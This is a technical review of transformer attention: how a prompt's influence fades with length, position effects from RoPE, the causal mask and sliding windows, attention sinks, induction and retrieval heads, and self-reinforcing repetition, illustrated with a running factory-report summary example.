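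The proof assumes that the hidden states never get too close to zero before normalisation. Xiang checked this assumption on sample texts but did not prove it. A simplified model with uniform attention in every layer reaches this rate, so no proof could remove the logarithms. That model also closely reproduces the curves of untrained Pythia.

For trained models, the constant *C* is so large that the limit is useless at any practical length. *C* grows exponentially with the gap between the highest and lowest logits. In the first three layers of trained Pythia-160m, the typical gap is 17 to 18, which corresponds to a factor of more than ten million. The limit would start to constrain a 30-token prompt only after hundreds of millions of tokens. The theorem therefore neither predicts nor contradicts the measured exponents of 0.55 to 0.7, and Xiang has no quantitative model that explains them.

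A corollary applies the same limit to the output. When the same text follows two different prompts, the model's next-token probabilities converge as that text grows. But the corollary covers only one token at a time, and the small differences it allows could add up over a long output, so it doesn't show that a prompt has no lasting effect.

### Direct path and relay

Xiang split each attention layer's contribution to the offset into two parts to see how the prompt's trace reaches later tokens. The direct part comes from attention weight on the prompt, and the relay part comes from attention weight on the text after it.

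In untrained Pythia-160m, relays carried 73% to 97% of the offset at the end of the text in every layer after the first. The relay part hardly shrank as the text grew, while the direct part shrank about as fast as it would under uniform attention. An untrained network thus keeps a trace of its prompt mainly by mixing the prompt into all the text that follows.

In the fully trained model, relays still accounted for about half of the offset from layer 3 up, but the split is harder to interpret. In the deeper layers, the direct part shrank with an exponent of about 0.4 and the relay part with an exponent of about 0.2, yet their sum shrank with an exponent of about 0.6. The sum can shrink faster than either part because the two point in partly opposite directions and increasingly cancel. Xiang therefore treats only the sum as reliable for this model, so the claim that training suppresses relays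 rests mainly on earlier checkpoints.

In those checkpoints, Pythia-160m behaved like the untrained network up to training step 128. Between steps 128 and 512, or after roughly 0.3 to 1 billion training tokens, the exponent in layer 11 rose from 0.41 to 0.68. Over the same period, attention stopped being nearly uniform and the relay part began to shrink with length. Until step 1,000, the first token held at most 0.3% of the attention in the layers Xiang examined, so attention sinks can't have started the faster forgetting. Xiang ran this analysis on one small model.

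Attention to the prompt predicted the offset poorly through most of training. It predicted the exponent only around steps 512 to 1,000. Before that, it did not account for the relays. Later, much of the attention went to sinks inside the prompt, which carried nothing specific to that prompt.

### Cancelling the dilution

If dilution causes the prompt's trace to fade, cancelling it should stop the fading. Xiang tested this by adding a bias to the logits of the prompt's tokens:

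$$b = \gamma \ln \frac{P+t}{P}$$

At full strength (γ = 1), the bias multiplies each prompt token's exponentiated logit by (*P* + *t*)/*P*. Under uniform attention, the prompt's share then levels off at one half instead of falling to zero. Yang and colleagues derive this result for the same formula. They also show that when γ is between 0 and 1, the share still falls, but only as *t*<sup>γ−1</sup>.

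In untrained Pythia-160m, full strength cut the last-layer exponent from 0.35 to 0.06, so the offset almost stopped shrinking. In the trained model, it cut the exponent from 0.65 to 0.25. Fitting a separate strength for each head brought the trained model's exponent to about zero, but raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by at least 140%, so the altered model worked very differently from the one Xiang had set out to explain.

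As a control, Xiang gave the same boost to an equally long stretch of text right after the prompt. The exponent fell only from 0.65 to 0.53, and perplexity rose by 10%, compared with 16% from boosting the prompt. General damage to the model therefore can't explain most of the effect.

Xiang concludes that forgetting requires dilution. For trained models, the experiment supports a slightly weaker claim, that extra attention to the prompt preserves its trace. A head may also give the prompt less weight because it is far away, and the extra attention would make up for that loss too.

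A half-strength boost raised perplexity much less, by 2.6%, and still lowered the exponent from 0.65 to 0.48. Xiang therefore tested whether it changed models' behaviour, as others had done with split-softmax, an earlier method for keeping a model to its system prompt. Two instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models had to answer only in French over 2,048 tokens. The half-strength boost raised the share of outputs entirely in French from 31% to 94% for the 0.5B model. For the 1.5B model, several boosts raised it from 84% to between 94% and 100%.

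As a side effect, the share of the 1.5B model's outputs that discussed the instruction itself in their second half rose from 19% to between 56% and 69%. The test forced the model to keep writing after its story had ended, and much of the extra text was filler. In eight-turn conversations, where replies could end naturally, mentions of the instruction in the late turns stayed at their usual level. The share of conversations entirely in French rose from 78% to 84% or 91%, depending on the strength, but with only 32 conversations per condition, these differences could be due to chance.

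A bias that grows with length seems to have little advantage over a fixed one. In Xiang's tests, a constant bias kept the models in French about as well as a growing one of the same average strength, and it caused less echoing in the single-turn test. Yang and colleagues found mixed results at 256 tokens. With the simplest control method, a constant bias gave 79% accuracy and a growing one 77%, but with Air-Decoding they gave 95% and 98%. The growing bias raised perplexity less in both cases, but still by about half. Their outputs never exceeded 512 tokens, which limited how much a bias that grows with length could help.

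### Whose text displaces the prompt

Xiang's main experiments used human-written passages, so they show how following text in general affects a prompt's influence but don't isolate the effect of text the model wrote itself. In a preliminary run with model-generated continuations, the exponents stayed within 0.1 of those for human-written text. This suggests that who wrote the text has little effect on how quickly the prompt's influence shrinks, though the run covered only a small set of hand-written prompts.

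The content of the text after the prompt matters more. When Xiang shuffled the sentences of the Wikipedia passages, the prompt's influence on the deeper layers of the trained models faded more slowly. For pairs of unrelated prompts, the last-layer exponent in Pythia-1b fell from 0.62 to 0.53. Shuffling made no difference in untrained Pythia-160m. Xiang suggests that coherent text gives the deeper layers relevant recent material to attend to, which displaces the prompt, but did not test this. If that is right, a model's own fluent summary would displace its source more than random sentences of the same length would.

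Marklová, Milička and colleagues (2026), in *Production and Perception in LLMs*, did use model-written text. They had Llama-3.1-8B write 100-token poems about 1,089 animals and pairs of animals, then fed each poem back to the model after a different prompt and compared each token's probability with its original value. Rewording the request for a poem changed the probabilities by 0.010 on average, and replacing it with a request to rate the poem changed them by 0.034.

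The rating prompt's effect faded as the poem grew, falling from about 0.041 at token 10 to 0.020 at token 100 on the researchers' fitted curve. The next word depended more on the poem so far and less on which prompt came before it. The difference between the two kinds of prompt also shrank in EuroLLM-9B and Mistral-7B-Instruct, but a gap remained in gemma-2-9b-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A hundred tokens is too short to tell whether that gap would close later. The experiment didn't include human-written poems for comparison, so it doesn't isolate the effect of authorship either.

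In Xiang's last test, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Pythia-160m wrote freely, each producing 32 texts per prompt. Xiang then used a simple classifier to try to identify the prompt from the words in a short window of the output. By 512 tokens, the classifier could no longer detect a changed detail, a paraphrase or a change of genre, but it still detected the prompt's language with 81% accuracy for Qwen and 84% for Pythia, where guessing would give 50%.

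The language set by the prompt lasted in the output, even though, when the following text was fixed, its trace in the hidden state faded about as fast as that of a one-word change. Xiang's explanation is that the prompt sets the language of the first few words, and each later word then follows from text already in that language. The language changes only when the model happens to switch, which Qwen did in 4 to 11 of its 32 texts per scene. The evidence is thin. There were only three scenes per model, and the classifier counted words in windows of 8 or 32 tokens, so it could easily miss a detail that the text still reflected.

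If the explanation holds, a source can keep influencing the output through the model's own earlier text, long after direct attention to the source has faded. That text can pass on errors, such as "May" where the source said "March," as well as correct details.

### Changing the softmax

Another response to dilution is to change the softmax itself. In *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, Nakanishi (2025) trained a small transformer with a separate learnable logit multiplier for each context length, and the learned multipliers closely followed the logarithm of the length. Scalable-Softmax therefore multiplies every logit by *s* ln *n*, where *n* is the number of tokens the head can attend to and *s* is a parameter learned separately for each head.

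In one of Nakanishi's examples, one token has a logit of 3 and all others have −2. Ordinary softmax gives that token 60% of the weight among 100 tokens and 1.5% among 10,000. Scalable-Softmax with *s* = 0.43 gives it more than 99% in both cases. In general, the top token keeps nearly all the weight in a long context if its logit exceeds every other token's by more than 1/*s*.

Nakanishi trained models with 162 million parameters on sequences of 1,024 tokens, then tested whether they could find a seven-digit number hidden in a longer text. With Scalable-Softmax, accuracy remained high in texts up to about ten times the training length, while the standard model failed beyond short contexts. Dilution may not account for the whole difference, because Nakanishi had also changed a position-encoding setting in all the models without retraining them, and this change alone made the standard model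 worse even on short texts. Swapping in Scalable-Softmax after training helped, but much less than using it from the start.

Length scaling also helped the document-finding model of Gollapudi and colleagues. Its accuracy at a million tokens rose from 0.2% to 20.0% with length scaling and a limit on how many documents some layers attend to. A conventional search model built on the same base scored 20.2%.

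The logarithm may not suit every head. Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, note that proposed multipliers range from the square root of ln *n* to the square of ln *n*. They prove that the right one depends on how many competitors have logits close to the highest. *AdaRoPE* (2026) argues that each head therefore needs its own scaling. Another option is to replace the softmax with a function that can give weak competitors a weight of exactly zero. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* shows that a fixed number of relevant tokens can then keep a constant share of attention at any length, if their logits are far enough above the others.

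These changes apply equally to tokens from the source and tokens from the model's own text. They protect a strong match from thousands of weak ones, whether or not the strong match is correct. If "May" in the summary has a slightly higher logit than "March" in the report, multiplying both logits by a larger number gives "May" even more of the weight.

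## How position affects what is attended to

As a model writes a long output, its own text is the nearest text in the context, and each new token moves the source one position further away. When the factory summary reaches 900 tokens, it fills the most recent 900 positions, and the 2,000-token report lies roughly 900 to 2,900 tokens back. In a conversation, a new user message or tool result can briefly be the nearest text instead.

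The causal mask favours early text, which is the source when a model is writing a summary. Other parts of the design favour recent text, and the strictest of these are layers that can attend only to the last thousand or so tokens.

### Rotary position encoding

Llama 3, Gemma and many other models use rotary position encoding, or RoPE, which makes a logit depend on how far apart two tokens are. It splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as an arrow in a plane, and rotates the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. For two tokens at distance *r*, the logit is then proportional to

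$$\sum_m \lVert q^{(m)} \rVert \, \lVert k^{(m)} \rVert \cos(\phi_m - r\,g_m), \qquad g_m = \theta^{-2(m-1)/d}$$

Here *φ<sub>m</sub>* is the angle from the query's arrow to the key's arrow before rotation, *g<sub>m</sub>* is the speed of rotation, *d* is the number of entries in each vector, and *θ* is a constant, originally 10,000. The fastest pair turns one radian per token and completes a circle in about six tokens, while the slowest takes about 60,000 tokens. Llama 3 uses a *θ* of 500,000, which makes the slow pairs even slower.

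RoPE's inventors argued that it makes attention decay with distance. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues, 2024) shows that this holds only in special cases. RoPE rotates query and key vectors according to their positions. If the two vectors start out aligned, rotation can only move them apart, but if they start out misaligned, it can bring them closer together.

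Suppose the wrong month is 300 tokens back in the summary and the right month is 1,400 tokens back in the report. If the arrows start out aligned, the cosine for the slowest pair is 1.00 at 300 tokens and 0.99 at 1,400. If they start out one radian apart, it is 0.57 and 0.65, so the more distant month gets the higher score. Barbero and colleagues also prove that for any query and any distance, there is a key that gets the most attention when it is at exactly that distance.

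*Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?* reports that Gemma 7B relies mostly on the slowly rotating pairs of dimensions in its rotary position encoding, whose angles change little over a few thousand tokens. A few heads use the fast pairs to attend to a fixed relative position, such as the token just before the current one. From the second output token on, the model wrote that previous token, so a head that attends to it gives nearly all its weight to the model's own text, whatever the source contains.

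### Distance without dilution

RoPE therefore leaves open whether a trained model attends less to distant text. Lei, Ding and colleagues measured this in two open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-31B-it, in *Stateful Reasoning via Insight Replay* (2026). Each model reasoned through 60 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and a larger model picked out five to seven key statements from each reasoning trace. The researchers then inserted neutral filler (newlines and spaces) between a statement and the final answer, increasing the distance by 10% to 40%.

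Filler also adds tokens that share the softmax's total weight, so a statement's attention weight would fall even if distance had no effect. Lei and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing logits, each of which depends on only one query and one key. When the distance increased by 40%, the average logit from the answer to the key statements fell by 19.2% in Qwen3-8B's last layer. In Gemma-4-31B-it, it fell by 3.3% in the last layer that attends to the whole context.

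These percentages don't measure how much attention the statements lost. A 19.2% fall in a logit from 5 to 4.04 cuts the token's weight relative to an unchanged competitor by 62%, while the same percentage fall from 1 to 0.81 cuts it by 17%. If the competitors' logits fall by the same amount, the relative weights don't change, and the researchers can't check for this because they recorded logits only for the key statements. The filler may also have changed the answer token's query, since the answer comes after the filler. An average over all heads can also fall even if a few heads still attend to the statement at any distance.

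The key statements were the model's own text, so the experiment shows that a model can attend less to its own text too as that text gets older. The experiment did not compare the model's own text with a source at the same distance.

If distance makes a statement harder to use, repeating it near the answer should help. With Qwen3-8B, repeating the key statements after the full reasoning raised the probability of the correct answer from 0.512 to 0.545. But nearness alone was not enough. With only the key statements, the probability was 0.387, and it fell to 0.127 when random text as long as the original reasoning came before them, even though they were just as close to the answer.

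Lei and colleagues turned restating into a method, Insight Replay, and tested it on six open-weight models and four benchmarks of mathematics, science and programming. Three rounds of restating raised average accuracy by 1.65 points. Just prompting the models to keep thinking raised it by 0.61 points, so restating accounts for about one point of the gain.

Even that may overstate the effect, because three rounds of restating used 36% more tokens than normal reasoning, while the prompt to keep thinking used 12% more. A single round used 14% more and gained 0.90 points, so restating added only about 0.3 points over that prompt at nearly equal length. The inserted text also repeated the question and prompted the model to verify each conclusion. In the researchers' worked example, the model corrected an arithmetic slip while checking a restated conclusion, which is as much a benefit of checking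 as of position.

### How the causal mask favours early text

The causal mask lets tokens attend only backwards, so early tokens can influence more of the sequence. *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling* (2026) explains that the earlier a token appears, the more tokens attend back to it. When a model writes a summary, this favours the source, because the source comes before the summary.

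Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, show how relays build up this advantage from layer to layer. Suppose attention is uniform and the model has written 18,000 tokens after a 2,000-token report. The report gets 10% of the attention in any one layer. Once relays count as well, the report supplies about 33% of the newest token's content after two layers and 60% after three. For *P* source tokens among *n* tokens in all, the two-layer figure is

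$$\frac{P}{n}\left(1 + \ln\frac{n}{P}\right)$$

Wu and colleagues prove that as layers are added, the content of every token eventually traces back to the first token alone. The theorem covers simplified networks with only attention, whereas a token's hidden state in a real transformer also keeps some of its own content. The advantage of early tokens doesn't cancel dilution, since the prompt's trace still faded in the trained models that Xiang measured.

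Some models counter the early bias by subtracting a penalty *m* from a logit for every token of distance. Wu and colleagues show that in a network with *L* layers, influence then peaks at a distance of about

$$r^* = \frac{L}{e^m - 1}$$

With 32 layers, influence peaks about 300 tokens back for a penalty of 0.1 and about 3,200 tokens back for a penalty of 0.01. A stronger penalty shifts influence towards recent text, while more layers shift it towards early text. The derivation for RoPE gives a similar trade-off with a much weaker decay, but it applies only to queries and keys that start out nearly aligned.

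Small attention networks trained to find the right label among eight item–label pairs were more biased towards early positions when they were deeper, even though the training data favoured no position. This was true with or without position encoding.

### The middle of the context

*Lost in the Middle* (Liu et al., 2024), the best-known work on position effects, showed that the tested models found information less accurately in the middle of a long input than at the beginning or end. When a model writes a summary as long as the report it summarizes, the middle of the context contains the end of the report and the start of the summary. A model with this weakness would therefore use the beginning of the report and the latest part of its summary most reliably.

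Those models are several generations old, so their results are a poor guide to current models. Wu and colleagues reproduced the U-shaped accuracy curve in their small networks when the training data put the answer at the first or last position, but not when the answer's position was random. The size of the dip in the middle therefore depends partly on training data and can differ between models with similar designs. The filler experiment also found a large difference between two newer models, though it measured logits rather than whether the models could find the information.

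### Attention sinks

The most common attention sink is the first token, which is usually a special token that marks the beginning of the sequence. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that, on a typical prompt, Llama 3.1 405B puts almost 80% of its attention on the first token.

One explanation is that a sink lets a head do nothing when no earlier token is relevant, even though its attention weights must sum to one. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B that attends to the previous token if it is an apostrophe and to the first token otherwise. The first token's value vector has the smallest norm, so attending to it adds almost nothing to the hidden state. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that softmax attention needs a sink for a task in which a head must act only when a trigger appears.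 ReLU attention can do the same task without one.

Sinks may also limit how far information spreads. Barbero and colleagues changed a single word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best". The hidden states of other tokens changed much more when the researchers had removed the first token.

Counting the first token as part of the source inflates the source's share of attention and can hide a decline in attention to the source's words. Suppose an attention head puts 80% of its weight on the first token and spreads the rest evenly over a 2,000-token report and the summary the model is writing. The table compares the source's share when the first token is included with its share when only the report's words are counted.

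| Summary tokens written | Source share with first token | Share of the report's words | Share of own text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| 18,000 | 82% | 2% | 18% |

The attention on the report's words falls to a fifth, but the usual measure falls by only eight points.

Leaving out the first token doesn't remove every sink. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) reports weaker sinks that form in the middle layers of models from 11 families. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) adds that punctuation can act as a local sink, which could inflate the share of attention attributed to the model's own text. It suggests identifying sinks by high attention weight combined with low value norm. Some models, such as DeepSeek-V4, have a built-in parameter that absorbs spare attention, but their first token can still receive a substantial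 amount.

The norm of a sink's value vector matters because some sinks carry information. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, found two kinds of sink in vision transformers. One kind has value vectors close to zero, while the other has value vectors of ordinary size and sends the same information to many tokens. The two kinds look alike in the attention weights. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) reports that removing heads with similar amounts of sink attention improved performance in some cases and reduced it in others.

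In a language model with a causal mask, the first token can attend only to itself, so it cannot hold information about the report that follows it, but attention sinks later in the sequence can.

### Layers with a sliding window

Some models save computation by restricting certain layers to a window of recent tokens. Gemma 4 alternates between layers with a 1,024-token window and global layers that attend to the whole context. The next table shows what a windowed layer can attend to in the factory example, leaving aside the user's request and the role markers.

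| Summary tokens written | Report tokens in window | Own tokens in window | Own tokens out of window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 | 0 | 0 |
| 400 | 624 | 400 | 0 |
| 1,024 | 0 | 1,024 | 0 |
| 3,000 | 0 | 1,024 | 1,976 |

When the model begins the summary, these layers already cannot attend to the first 976 tokens of the report. Once the summary is 1,024 tokens long, every head in these layers attends only to the model's own text, however relevant the report is.

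A layer with a sliding attention window can, for a time, attend to an error in the summary but not to the correct date in the source. Suppose the window covers about 1,020 tokens, the report gives March at its 1,500th token, and the model writes May at the 100th token of the summary. March leaves the window after about 520 summary tokens, and May leaves after about 1,120. After that, the layer can attend to neither date, so the window could increase or reduce late errors.

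The source can still influence the output through the global layers, or by relay through the windowed layers, each of which can carry information up to 1,023 positions forward. In a model with only windowed layers, information from the first of 20,000 tokens would need 20 layers to reach the last. Wu and colleagues prove that early tokens still come to dominate in such a network if it has enough layers, but a smaller window slows this down. Once the output is longer than the window, any route from the source through windowed layers alone has to pass through the model's own text.

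### Stored history and position indices

As a context grows, both the position indices and the amount of stored text increase. Kim, Godiva and colleagues (2026), in *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations*, separated the two effects in Moshi and PersonaPlex, speech models that listen and talk at the same time. Both models use a sliding window that keeps only the latest four minutes in the cache, which stores the keys and values of earlier tokens. When the researchers played them recorded conversations for up to an hour, both models produced gibberish in all 40 runs, starting after about 13 minutes on average.

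Kim and colleagues played the same 90 seconds of audio to each model twice, once with an empty cache and once after a long conversation, keeping the position indices and sampling settings the same. The models' uncertainty about the next text token averaged 0.28 nats with an empty cache, equivalent to choosing between about 1.3 equally likely tokens, and 7.76 nats after a long conversation, equivalent to choosing between about 2,300.

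Kim and colleagues added 100,000 to every position index in one test and kept all indices within the training range in another. Uncertainty still rose after about 12 minutes in both tests, so the change in the models' behaviour came from the stored history, not the position indices.

Kim and colleagues trace the gibberish to the sliding window, which eventually discards the first entry in the cache. Keeping that one entry prevented gibberish in all 30 test runs, while keeping any other single early entry failed to prevent it in at least one run. The experiment doesn't show that the models' own words caused the gibberish. The history also contained the other speaker's audio, and gibberish appeared even when the input was silent.

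In a PersonaPlex run that kept the first cache entry, that entry drew more than 60% of the attention after the window had moved past it, so it acted as an attention sink. The researchers suggest that the models depend on this entry because every training segment started with an empty cache and so included such an entry. If so, a text model trained with sliding windows on much longer sequences would not necessarily fail in the same way.

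The models' own recent words did contribute to another failure, repetition. Kim and colleagues inserted the word "purple" into the models' output at points where neither model would otherwise have said it. After 32 insertions, "purple" made up 28.4% of PersonaPlex's words over the next 20 seconds, but less than 10% of Moshi's.

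## How attention heads copy earlier statements

Some attention heads attend to an earlier passage that resembles the newest text and raise the probability of whatever came next in that passage. This can make the model more likely to repeat any statement in the context, whether it comes from the source or from the model's own text.

### Match, then copy

Induction heads are the best-understood copying heads. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe a circuit of two heads in different layers:

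1. In an earlier layer, one head attends from each token to the token just before it and adds information about that token to the hidden state. If the text contains "in May", the hidden state at "May" now records that "in" came before it.
2. In a later layer, the induction head looks for tokens whose record matches the newest token. If the newest token is "in", the head attends to "May" and raises its logit as the next token.

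The same procedure works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred in training. Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by giving a model a random sequence of tokens twice in a row. During the repeat, an induction head attends to the token that came next the first time and makes the model more likely to predict it.

Suppose production at the plant "ended in March" according to the factory report, but the plant "closed in May" according to paragraph two of the model's summary. In paragraph nine, the model has just written "After the plant closed in", and the next word should be a month. The report's sentence matches only the last word, "in", while the summary's sentence matches "the plant closed in". If the longer match gives May a logit of 8 and the shorter one gives March a logit of 6, May gets 88% of their combined weight. The head copies the wrong month even though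 the right one is in the context, and its calculation doesn't take into account who wrote each sentence.

The evidence that models rely on induction heads is strongest for small models. Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers and switched off individual heads more than 50,000 times. In small models, removing induction heads greatly reduced the benefit of earlier context, but their evidence for large models is mostly correlational. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar test on artificial token sequences. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted the next token no better than chance. A 3-billion-parameter model stayed above chance but did much worse. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference.

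### Which earlier passage the head chooses

A real summary rarely repeats its own wording exactly, and a word such as "in" has dozens of earlier occurrences. Olsson and colleagues suggest that induction heads in large models also match phrases that are similar but not identical, so after "the factory shut in", a head could copy the month that followed "the plant closed in".

*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) tested which earlier passage copying heads use when a novel contains several possible matches. The heads used the passage whose preceding words had the longest exact match with the current text only about half the time. They typically copied from a passage in the same scene or about the same person. For instance, they completed "to pay the" from "to tell the coach" in the preceding chariot scene.

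The researchers also added each method of choosing what to copy to a simple word-based predictor and measured how much more often the predictor matched the model's top choice. Copying from the passages the heads selected added about 1.6 percentage points, compared with 0.96 for the best rule that used only the text and 0.6 to 0.7 for always taking the latest occurrence. These gains are small, but they suggest the heads respond to more than recency and exact wording. In the factory example, the report and the summary describe the same closure, so matching by topic would find both dates.

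### Retrieval heads

Induction heads continue a pattern. Retrieval heads copy a requested piece of information from a long text. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, identified them by hiding a sentence, the "needle", in a long unrelated document and asking the model about it. A head gets credit for a needle token if the model writes that token at the moment when the head attends to it more than to any other token in the context. The head's score is the share of the needle it copies in this way:

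$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

*k* is the set of tokens in the needle and *g<sub>h</sub>* is the set of tokens the head copied. A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged the score over about 600 tests per model, with documents of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and the needle at ten depths. The models came from the Llama-2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen1.5 families.

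Between 3% and 6% of heads scored above 0.1, the threshold for a retrieval head, and 45% to 73% scored zero. Fine-tuning a model for chat or for longer contexts left its retrieval heads largely the same.

Wu and colleagues then masked the highest-scoring heads. Masking 50 of them, about 5% of all heads, brought every model's score on the needle test below 50, while masking random heads lowered scores much less. The models still wrote fluently but gave wrong answers. One model, asked about a needle that recommended eating a sandwich in Dolores Park, recommended going to the beach. In a more realistic test, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 answered questions about recent news articles. Masking retrieval heads lowered its F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, by 9.2% in one condition and 23.1% in another, while masking random heads had no significant effect.

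When a model invented an answer, its retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token, a common attention sink. *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs* (2025) found the same pattern in heads that help detect hallucinations, and many of those heads were among the model's top 25 copying heads. But some wrong answers came from retrieval heads that were active but attended to the wrong passage. The factory example would be this second kind of error, so a detector that looks for inactive copying heads could miss it.

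*Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied the same criterion to each generated token separately and found that more heads take part than the averages suggest. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 13 heads copied from the needle at a typical step, but 238 of the model's 1,024 heads did so at least once. The set of active heads also changed quickly. Of the heads active at either of two consecutive steps, only about 28% were active at both.

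Lin and colleagues found that masking the heads that were copying at each step reduced retrieval accuracy far more than masking the same number of heads with the highest average scores. When they masked 20 of the heads chosen step by step, accuracy fell from 100% to zero, even though other heads took over some of the copying. The comparison favours the heads chosen step by step, because the researchers selected them for attending to the right token at that moment.

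The copying criterion also excludes heads that matter for summaries. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that the criterion can miss heads that retrieve by meaning, as in a paraphrase. *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts* (2025) identifies "contextual heads", which control the model's overall attention to relevant passages. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, only five of the top 20 contextual heads were among the top 20 retrieval heads.

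### Whether the same heads copy from both texts

Attention heads that copy from the source can in principle also copy from the model's own earlier text. *DySCO* (2026) defines a retrieval head as one that attends to an earlier occurrence of the token the model is writing, anywhere in the input or in the text generated so far. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) explains that the head's attention covers generated tokens too, but that the usual score counts only copies from the needle, the passage planted in the input for the model to find. The score therefore can't show whether a head also copies from the model's own text.

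Wu and colleagues found an indirect hint that retrieval heads also attend to the model's own earlier text. Masking these heads hardly affected Mistral's answers to knowledge and mathematics questions when it answered immediately, but made them much worse when it reasoned step by step first. They suggest this is because each step refers back to the question and to earlier reasoning. However, in the errors they describe, the model had missed information in the question, so the result doesn't establish that the heads attend to the model's own steps.

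Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, come closer to directly comparing a model's repetition of its own text with its repetition of text first supplied in the prompt. They let Pythia models continue the openings of human-written sentences until the output fell into a repeating cycle. They then prompted each model with the repeated sequence given twice, which led it to produce the same cycle.

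In Pythia-1.4b, two heads helped continue the cycle both when it arose naturally and when it began in the prompt. Another head promoted the cycle in the first case and suppressed it in the second. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of authorship, because the natural cycles followed other text, while the prompted ones followed only copies of themselves. The models had also originally written the copies in the prompt.

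Researchers have directly measured attention shares, but not copying. In *Role-Break in Attention Heads*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) recorded how each head in two image-reading models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, divided its attention among the system prompt, the image, the user's text and the model's own text. Each head had a characteristic average split, which was almost identical in two separate halves of the data (a correlation of at least 0.9999). So heads differ in how much they attend to the model's own text, but this could be because some favour nearby tokens, which in a caption are mostly the model's own. The measurements also don't show whether a head that copies from the source would copy from the caption too.

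*Not All Tokens and Heads Are Equally Important* (2025) reports that masking heads that attend mainly to text reduced hallucinations in image descriptions, but it doesn't separate the user's text from the model's own. Nobody appears to have published a decisive test, which would put the same sentence once in the source and once in the model's output, at equal distances, and compare which heads copy it.

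### How repetition reinforces itself

If copying makes a statement more likely to recur, each recurrence should make the next more likely still. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured this in *Learning to Break the Loop* by feeding a model the same sentence 100 times in a row. They did this with 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books, and 1,000 sequences of random words. The model was a 750-million-parameter transformer trained on Wikipedia articles.

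When a sentence appeared a second time, more than 90% of its words had a higher probability than the first time. The average probability kept rising with further copies until it levelled off. Even random words became more likely, but the probability of sentences that were likely from the start rose faster and levelled off at a higher value. Xu and colleagues conclude that a model that always picks the most likely token tends to repeat itself because the sentences it writes already have a high probability.

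*When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (Chen and Wang, 2026) extended the measurement to 200 repetitions and eleven instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The probability of repetition rose steeply over the first few copies. It then kept rising slowly for most models, but dipped slightly for three of them after 60 to 110 repetitions. After 200 repetitions, the typical probability of the next repeated token ranged from about 99.75% for Llama-3.2-3B to more than 99.99999% for Gemma-2-9B.

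Common sampling settings can turn a likely repetition into a certain one. Top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.9 keeps only the most likely tokens that together reach 90% probability. If the repeated token reaches 90% alone, it is the only token that can be chosen. This was still the case during the last ten repetitions in 71% to 100% of the tested sequences, depending on the model. When Chen and Wang let models write freely with the recommended settings, Llama-3.1-8B looped in 16% of structured outputs, such as tables and lists, and in 7% of prose outputs.

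The effect of repeating a word on the text immediately after it doesn't reliably predict the effect further on. In *When More Becomes Less* (2026), Wang repeated a single noun up to 30 times and measured its probability in two places. Directly after the repeated block, three models gave the noun a higher probability the more often it had appeared, up to a plateau at about 20 copies. In a new clause after the block, the probability rose at first and then fell. Averaged over nouns, it fell from its peak in all 13 models tested, by between 14% and 73%. Qwen2.5-14B gave the noun a probability of 0.223 after three copies and 0.065 after 30.

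In four models that Wang examined more closely, 30 copies still raised the noun's probability, from below 0.001 without the block to between 0.042 and 0.260. Ten of the eleven models that generate text from left to right had their highest average probability at three copies or more. If dates in ordinary sentences behave like nouns in a repeated block, a few restatements in a summary are therefore more likely to strengthen a claim than to weaken it.

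A model can also start to loop before its wording repeats. In *Circular Reasoning* (2026), Duan, Pang and colleagues tested reasoning models on 700 problems chosen to provoke loops. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the hidden states began to cycle while the sentences still had different wording but much the same meaning. Once the loop had started, attention went mainly to sinks and recent tokens, and the recent tokens were by then the repeated text. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B repeated whole statements on 45% of the problems, compared with 0.3% for the closed model Claude Opus 4.1 with reasoning turned on. The problems were extreme cases, so these rates are a poor guide to ordinary use.

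*Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* reports a similar build-up in speech models. The word that dominated a PersonaPlex loop was already becoming more frequent before the loop began. The more times the researchers inserted the word "purple", the more often it recurred.

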